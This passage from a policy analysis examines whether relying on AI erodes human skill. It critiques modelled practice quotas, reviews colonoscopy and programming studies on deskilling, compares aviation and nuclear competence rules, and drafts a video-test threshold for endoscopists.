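| 10% of tasks | 0.218 | 37% | 73% |
| 20% of tasks | 0.305 | 92% | 62% |
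| 30% of tasks | 0.418 | 163% | 48% |
| 40% of tasks | 0.528 | 232% | 34% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 20 per cent rule, which "preserves 92% more capability" than the baseline. That is correct but easy to misread, because the baseline is so low. People who spent one day in five without AI would still lose more than three-fifths of their starting skill, ending barely above 0.3, the level the paper treats as collapse. Only the 40 per cent rule takes them past 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. The introduction's claim that a 20 per cent rule preserves most of people's capability does not match these results.

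The team also found that AI failures raise skill, because people have to do the work themselves. With AI unavailable a quarter of the time, final skill was 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. But the model leaves out the harm that unskilled people do while the AI is down, which is the harm Gan and Gan set out to limit. A planned exercise would provide the practice without that harm.

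### How much of the model rests on measurements

Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from studies of airline pilots, students using a chatbot, doctors performing colonoscopies and drivers using GPS. Each estimate uses a single figure for the decline over a period, so almost any curve would fit that figure equally well.

For pilots, the figure is a 38 per cent decline over 240 months of autopilot use, or about 0.002 a month. The source given for the 38 per cent is *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014). Casner and Schooler asked 18 pilots what they were thinking about during a simulated arrival, and did not report a 38 per cent failure rate. The number matches a result from Casner and colleagues, in which six of 16 pilots did not fly the published heading after abandoning an approach.

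The share of pilots who fail a test is a poor measure of how much skill they have lost, because it also depends on how skilled they were to begin with. A small loss could make half of them fail if most had been just good enough to pass, while a large loss might produce no failures if they had all been far above the pass mark. Park and colleagues argue that the failure rate still approximates the decline in skill because the pilots had once mastered the tasks, but nobody had tested these pilots earlier, so their original pass rate is unknown.

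The estimated forgetting rate also depends on the choice of task. In the same experiment, pilots failed one of the other navigation tasks 44 per cent of the time and the rest between 0 and 25 per cent of the time. Pooling all eight tasks gives a failure rate of 17 per cent, which would cut the estimate by more than half under the paper's method.

The estimated forgetting rates have little bearing on the tipping point. The main simulations use a rate of 0.03 per step, which is not the estimate for any of the four groups, and a step has no fixed length. The rate for pilots is also below the range the team tested, and the team expects the tipping point for skills that fade so slowly to be higher than 0.85.

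Park and colleagues had more data for a separate test, which used mathematics scores from the international PISA school tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fitted the scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. But they used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and internet adoption may have risen alongside many other changes in schools. They also entered delegation as data instead of having the model calculate it, so the test did not cover the feedback between skill and delegation that produces a tipping point. They describe the 0.85 as a "model-derived hypothesis" and not an established fact.

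#### The comparison with aviation rules

The paper also cites two FAA alerts as a precedent and says they effectively implement mandatory practice, but the alerts are only advice. It describes the practice as happening during cruise, whereas the FAA's advice is mainly about departures and arrivals. Requiring 20 per cent of flying to be manual would also be the kind of quota the FAA warns against.

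### What each model implies for a threshold

Gan and Gan offer a method for setting a minimum level of performance. Someone chooses which errors matter, what share of them people must catch and how many false alarms they may raise, and the method converts those choices into a test score. It applies however capable the AI is. It can show what meeting a target would require, but it cannot determine whether a target such as 90 per cent is right.

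Park and colleagues propose that practice should become compulsory once AI capability passes a threshold. They measure capability by dividing a model's scores on four tests, covering knowledge, coding, medicine and law, by those of human experts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, averaged 0.86, just over the threshold. A lower estimate of its bar exam score reduces the average to 0.83, just under the threshold. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. A regulator who accepted this threshold would have had to act years ago, based on a small difference that depended on one exam score.

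A practice floor is easier to use, but similar models disagree widely about how high it should be. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, keeping delegation fixed removes the feedback, and skill settles at the same level wherever it started. With the forgetting rate from their examples, 20 per cent practice would leave skill at 0.11 of the maximum. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) calculates that people must stay engaged in 75 per cent of software work and 92 per cent of radiology to keep their skill constant. He assumes that people learn only when the AI fails, so a more reliable AI requires more human engagement. The answers differ because the models make different assumptions about how people learn and forget, and none of the models is a sound basis for a specific quota.

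### Data that would decide between them

A good study would follow the same people before and after they start using AI, and test them regularly without it. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to teams in random order, so that researchers can compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. Researchers would also randomly choose some teams for extra training, to find out whether it prevents any decline. If unaided skill stayed the same despite less practice, the assumption that it fades would be wrong for that task, and the organisation would not need to pay for a reserve.

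Testing for a tipping point would also require AI systems of different capability. Park and colleagues predict a sudden drop in skill as capability rises, whereas simpler models predict a gradual one. Researchers could assign people of varying starting skill to weaker or stronger versions of the same tool and see whether any drop occurs at the same capability for everyone. They could then remove the tool and measure how quickly people regain their skill. The same experiment could test the practice figures by having some groups do 10, 20 or 40 per cent of their work unaided.

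## Applying the rules for pilots and navigators to AI

Researchers have only begun to test how well people do their jobs without AI after a period of using it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, an endoscopist, draws the camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark anything in the video that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths. Hospitals can switch the software off, so researchers can measure what doctors find without it.

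### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that adopted AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 that doctors performed without AI in the three months after it. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

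The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

It is less certain that the doctors lost skill. The researchers compared different patients before and after, and had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published criticisms, including one about the study's other measures. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested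 that a heavier workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list.

The study contains other reasons for doubt. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the rate before the AI was introduced, though that gap could be chance. AI usually raises detection, so something else, such as the workload or a change in the patients, may have lowered it for everyone. The fall was also very uneven. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, and chance could easily explain the men's fall.

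Once they had the AI, the doctors still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it. If that much practice could not preserve a skill built up over decades for even three months, the minimums for unaided practice that Park and colleagues modelled, 20 or 40 per cent, would be unlikely to preserve it either. A change in habits seems a more likely explanation for the decline than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

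### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

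| Group | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent, so a modest loss of skill remains possible. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors had also gained an average of 17 months' experience since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss.

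*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent kept improving without AI, and the rest showed no significant change. As in Norway, however, ordinary improvement over time could have masked some deskilling.

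Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas those in their Norwegian study had stopped. They suggest that any harm may wear off after doctors stop using AI. A temporary drop would still matter, because people need their unaided skills on the first day the AI fails. The Norwegian results are averaged over a whole phase without AI, so they could miss a dip in the first week.

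These studies weaken the case that AI deskills endoscopists, but they don't rule it out. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, only the Polish study provided direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI.

### Learning to program with AI

The experienced endoscopists had mastered their skill before AI arrived. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects people who are still learning. They randomly assigned software developers to work with an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant, then gave them a quiz.

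Developers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent, against 67 per cent for those who had written the code by hand, according to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The gap was largest in debugging, which means working out why code fails. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the AI group learned less without saving much time, though results varied with how people used the assistant.

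Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. But the experiment covered only one library and one short task, and it does not show whether the gap would last. InfoQ (2026) reported an objection from the writer Tom Smykowski that the experiment measures how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. The objection is fair, but every newcomer to a profession is learning something new, and people need debugging skill to check code that an AI has written.

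*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that other controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI help improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or worse. The results depend heavily on how the help is designed, which may be why the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did not suffer. A polyp detector shows trainees what they have overlooked, while a coding assistant can do the whole task for them.

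### Proposals for doctors and the law on overseers

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply aviation's experience to medicine. Three of the ten authors work in Lufthansa's flight safety department, and most of the others are eye specialists. The paper proposes that clinicians do a minimum amount of work without AI, and that hospitals use the results to check whether people or software are getting worse. Trainees would perhaps have to reach basic competence before using AI. Simulator exercises would include cases in which the AI fails, and hospitals that use AI routinely would sometimes switch it off without notice.

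The team also point out that most doctors have no regular tests of their diagnostic accuracy after their specialist exams. One of the few exceptions is the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade the images.

Ong and colleagues do not specify an amount of practice, a pass mark or a consequence for failing. Their "manual proficiency quotas" also go further than the FAA, which advises airlines against hand-flying quotas that lack validated evidence. Ong and colleagues describe the loss of skill through automation as predictable and reversible, but "predictable" is too strong because nobody has measured how fast airline pilots lose their skills. Their most promising idea is unannounced breaks from AI, which could reveal inattention that a scheduled test would miss. During these breaks, though, real patients would go without whatever benefit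 the AI provides.

Endoscopists already have some professional guidance. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) set out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. They recommend monitoring detection rates before, during and after AI is introduced. If the results are bad, a hospital might withdraw the AI, and it might need a period without AI to see how doctors perform on their own. The guidance rests on expert opinion, is not binding and does not specify how large a fall in detection rates should prompt action. It also makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence.

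Gan and Gan summarise two provisions of the EU AI Act on human oversight of systems the law classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

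The Act does not specify how overseers should keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it. An organisation could train its overseers well, let them work with AI for five years and never find out whether they can still recognise its mistakes. Regulators could fill this gap with guidance on testing, without changing the law.

### The rule for nuclear operators

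The US rules for nuclear reactor operators are a more complete model than anything in the AI Act. They require a minimum amount of recent work and regular tests, and they give people who fall short a way to requalify.

Operators must work 56 to 60 hours of shifts each quarter, depending on shift length. According to Gan and Gan, those who miss the minimum must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before they resume normal duties. Each year, every licensed operator also takes an operating test and practises handling specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

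Each part covers a weakness in the others. The shifts keep operators familiar with their plant, and the annual test can catch someone whose skill has faded despite regular work. Supervised return lets operators resume their careers after a long illness or months in another job, without putting them straight back in charge.

A doctor who reads scans with AI every day would easily meet the equivalent of the shift requirement, so a hospital that copied only that part would learn nothing about unaided skill. The test would have to include work with the AI off. Gan and Gan cite no evidence that 56 hours, 40 hours or one year is the right figure, and no comparison of operators with and without the rule, so the structure is a better precedent than the numbers.

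### Which conditions carry over

Rules for pilots and reactor operators work under conditions that many AI users do not meet. Endoscopists meet most of these conditions, but members of the public who use AI to find and judge information meet almost none.

| Condition | Airline pilot | Endoscopist | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined task | Fly an approach within stated limits | Find adenomas, which a laboratory can confirm | Anything from checking a news story to judging a symptom |
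| Known failure | The autopilot disconnects and an alarm sounds | A detector that is off is obvious, but a missed polyp gives no sign | A wrong answer can look just like a right one |
| Licensed workforce | Yes, with regular tests | Yes, but with few tests after qualification | No |
| Simulator | Realistic and officially approved | Recorded examinations can test part of the skill | Test questions can cover a few kinds of judgement |
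| Enforcement | A regulator can ground the pilot | A hospital can restrict what the doctor does | Nobody has comparable power |

Even the endoscopist's well-defined task is hard to score fairly. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 per cent of younger ones, so a doctor with many young patients would look worse than an equally skilled colleague with older patients. Before AI was introduced, detection rates at the four centres ranged from 21.7 to 39.7 per cent, and two centres would already have fallen below a fixed minimum of 25 per cent.

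When an AI fails visibly, as when a detector shuts down, doctors can look harder or postpone the examination. To test how doctors handle failures without warning, examiners need to leave the AI on and include cases that it gets wrong. Ong and colleagues contrast automatic landing systems, which have certified wind limits and standard alerts, with language models, which can give a false answer confidently. A family doctor who asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses has a licence and a regulator, like the endoscopist, but has a much less defined task and gets less warning of failure.

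Enforcement is also weaker in medicine. Aviation has strong central regulators, whereas many separate bodies often share responsibility for safety in healthcare. A hospital could adopt a test, but a doctor who failed it might be able to work elsewhere. Rules would be even harder to enforce in software companies, because most programmers need no licence. An employer could still decide who may approve changes to an important system without AI.

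### People who use AI for information

By late 2025, 31 per cent of US adults said they interacted with AI several times a day, according to survey figures that Margondai and colleagues cite. Suppose one of these adults asks a chatbot whether a claim about a vaccine is true. Checking the claim without AI requires finding relevant sources, judging which are reliable and noticing when they disagree. People vary widely in this skill and many never had much of it, so a poor test score would not show that AI had weakened it.

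A licensing rule makes little sense for this person. No one could enforce a minimum amount of practice without monitoring private activity, and cutting people off from a source of information because they failed a test would be a serious harm. The person may also be better off relying on a good AI than on their own search. For the public, any useful rule would have to apply to institutions.

A government could still test a random sample of adults every few years by giving them claims to check, with and without AI. The US Navy learned a great deal about its junior officers by testing 164 of them, chosen at random. A similar survey could reveal a decline in skill across a population without penalising anyone, though it would not establish that AI was the cause. Schools can go further by setting exams without AI and making a qualification depend on passing them.

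### When two AI models disappeared for 19 days

People who work with AI faced a real interruption in the summer of 2026, after the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States, according to Just Security. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a Lawfare article in which Alan Rozenshtein points out that the order in effect shut both models down worldwide, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on a large scale. Few users could have planned for the order, since it relied on an unprecedented use of export control law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

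About two weeks later, the department let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. It removed the restrictions on both models on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

Planners should take several features of the interruption seriously. Both models became unavailable at the same time, so a company that used one as a backup for the other had no backup. Two GPS receivers on a ship have the same weakness, since jamming the satellites' signals can disable both. A legal order caused the interruption, and no record of technical reliability would have predicted it. Access also returned in stages, and a small firm or a foreign hospital could not count on being among the first to regain it.

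Nineteen days is too short to train people in most professional skills, so an organisation had to manage with the skill its staff already had. Gan and Gan's reserve calculation addresses this problem.

However, the episode was a poor test of unaided skill, because the order covered only two models. Users could switch to older Claude models or to another company's, so probably few had to work without any AI. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The letter is good evidence that they valued the models, but not that they depended on them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of users' work before, during and after the withdrawal.

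For most organisations, an agreement with a second AI company would have been the quickest protection. That agreement might not help if an order covered every US developer, so an organisation that cannot stop work might also want a model that it runs on its own computers. Unaided skill matters most for work that has to continue even if both backups fail.

### The case for relying on AI

Practising without AI can harm patients now to protect others from a failure that may never happen. Across 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The benefit in ordinary practice is probably smaller. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports a rate of 29.5 per cent with AI and 27.3 per cent without it in 17,604 colonoscopies. Most of the gain came from very small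 adenomas, and advanced adenomas were no more common in the AI group.

On those figures, if doctors did a tenth of their colonoscopies without AI, they would miss adenomas in roughly two to eight more patients per 1,000 examined. Even if this practice completely prevented a fall in unaided detection as large as the Polish one, it would increase the total number of patients with a detected adenoma only if the AI were unavailable for more than about 4 to 14 per cent of examinations. A reliable detector should be unavailable much less often than that.

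AI may also reduce the number of patients who develop bowel cancer. In a conference study reported by the HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11 per cent of patients who had a colonoscopy after AI was introduced developed bowel cancer six to 36 months later, compared with 0.21 per cent of earlier patients. That would be one fewer cancer for every 1,000 patients, though other improvements between the two periods may explain some of the difference. AI also raised detection of adenomas in the US health system for military veterans, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A quarter of the endoscopists surveyed there worried about relying on it too much.

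Research on calculators is a further reason not to assume that relying on AI will weaken people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Generative AI may differ because it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but researchers still have to test that hypothesis.

A second machine may also be a better backup than a person. A hospital could keep a second detector from another manufacturer and postpone routine colonoscopies for a few days if both failed. As AI improves, the gap between a working system and an unaided expert will grow in many tasks, so each hour of unaided practice will mean a larger drop in performance, and a second AI will become more attractive. Merchant ships made a similar choice when they gave up Morse code and replaced radio operators with two independent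 ways of calling for help.

These are good arguments against requiring everyone to practise on real cases, but they are weaker against testing, because a test on recorded cases puts no patient at risk. Doctors who perform colonoscopies also have a reason to keep their skill while the AI is working, because a detector can mark only what the camera shows and the doctor still has to look behind the folds of the bowel. In Norway, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests that their patients would lose little from unaided practice.

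### A draft threshold for endoscopists

Colonoscopy is a good subject for a first draft of a rule because the task is clear and hospitals already record the results. The draft below sets a minimum performance on a test but no practice quota, since the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. Hospitals could decide how to keep their doctors above the minimum.

| Part | Draft rule | Evidence for the value |
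|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise polyps on colonoscopy video without AI | Good reason to choose this task, since higher adenoma detection goes with better cancer prevention |
| Test | 200 unfamiliar video clips, half of them showing a polyp | The number gives adequate precision, but no evidence here shows that scores predict results with patients |
| Floor | Find at least 75 of the 100 polyps and wrongly flag no more than 20 of the other clips | None; both figures are placeholders |
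| Interval | Before AI arrives, three months later, then every year | Weak; three months comes from the Polish study and one year from the nuclear rule |
| Consequence | Retake the test within a month; after a second failure, use a working detector for every colonoscopy until passing | The one-month limit has no evidence behind it |
| Return | 20 supervised colonoscopies without AI, then a new test | None for the figure of 20 |

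The test uses recordings because a doctor's own detection rate is too imprecise. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by that doctor before the change and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after.

With 100 polyps, the test can separate strong from weak performers fairly well. A doctor who finds 80 per cent of such polyps in the long run has about a 9 per cent chance of failing the first attempt and less than a 1 per cent chance of failing both. A doctor who finds only 65 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of passing at least once. The limit on false alarms stops doctors from passing by flagging everything.

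A doctor who fails the test twice could keep working with AI, because the test only shows a weakness in working without it. If the detector broke down, doctors who had passed would take the urgent cases and the hospital would postpone the rest. The hospital would therefore always need at least one of these doctors on duty, just as a ship needs only a few people who can use a sextant.

If the Polish doctors had become less attentive but could still recognise polyps as well as before, they might pass the test easily by concentrating for an hour, then go back to looking less carefully. Watching clips also does not test how well a doctor moves the camera. To catch these problems, a national registry could combine results from many hospitals and compare unaided detection before and after hospitals introduced AI, adjusting for patients' age and sex. Where only some rooms have AI, as in the Japanese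 hospital, the registry could use examinations from the other rooms without withholding AI from anyone who would otherwise have had it.

A professional society could replace several of the placeholders before making the rule binding. It could test a few hundred endoscopists on the clips, choosing doctors whose hospitals have not yet adopted AI, and set the pass mark by finding which scores go with acceptable detection in patients. Retesting the same doctors after three and 12 months of using AI would show whether their ability declines and whether a yearly test is frequent enough.
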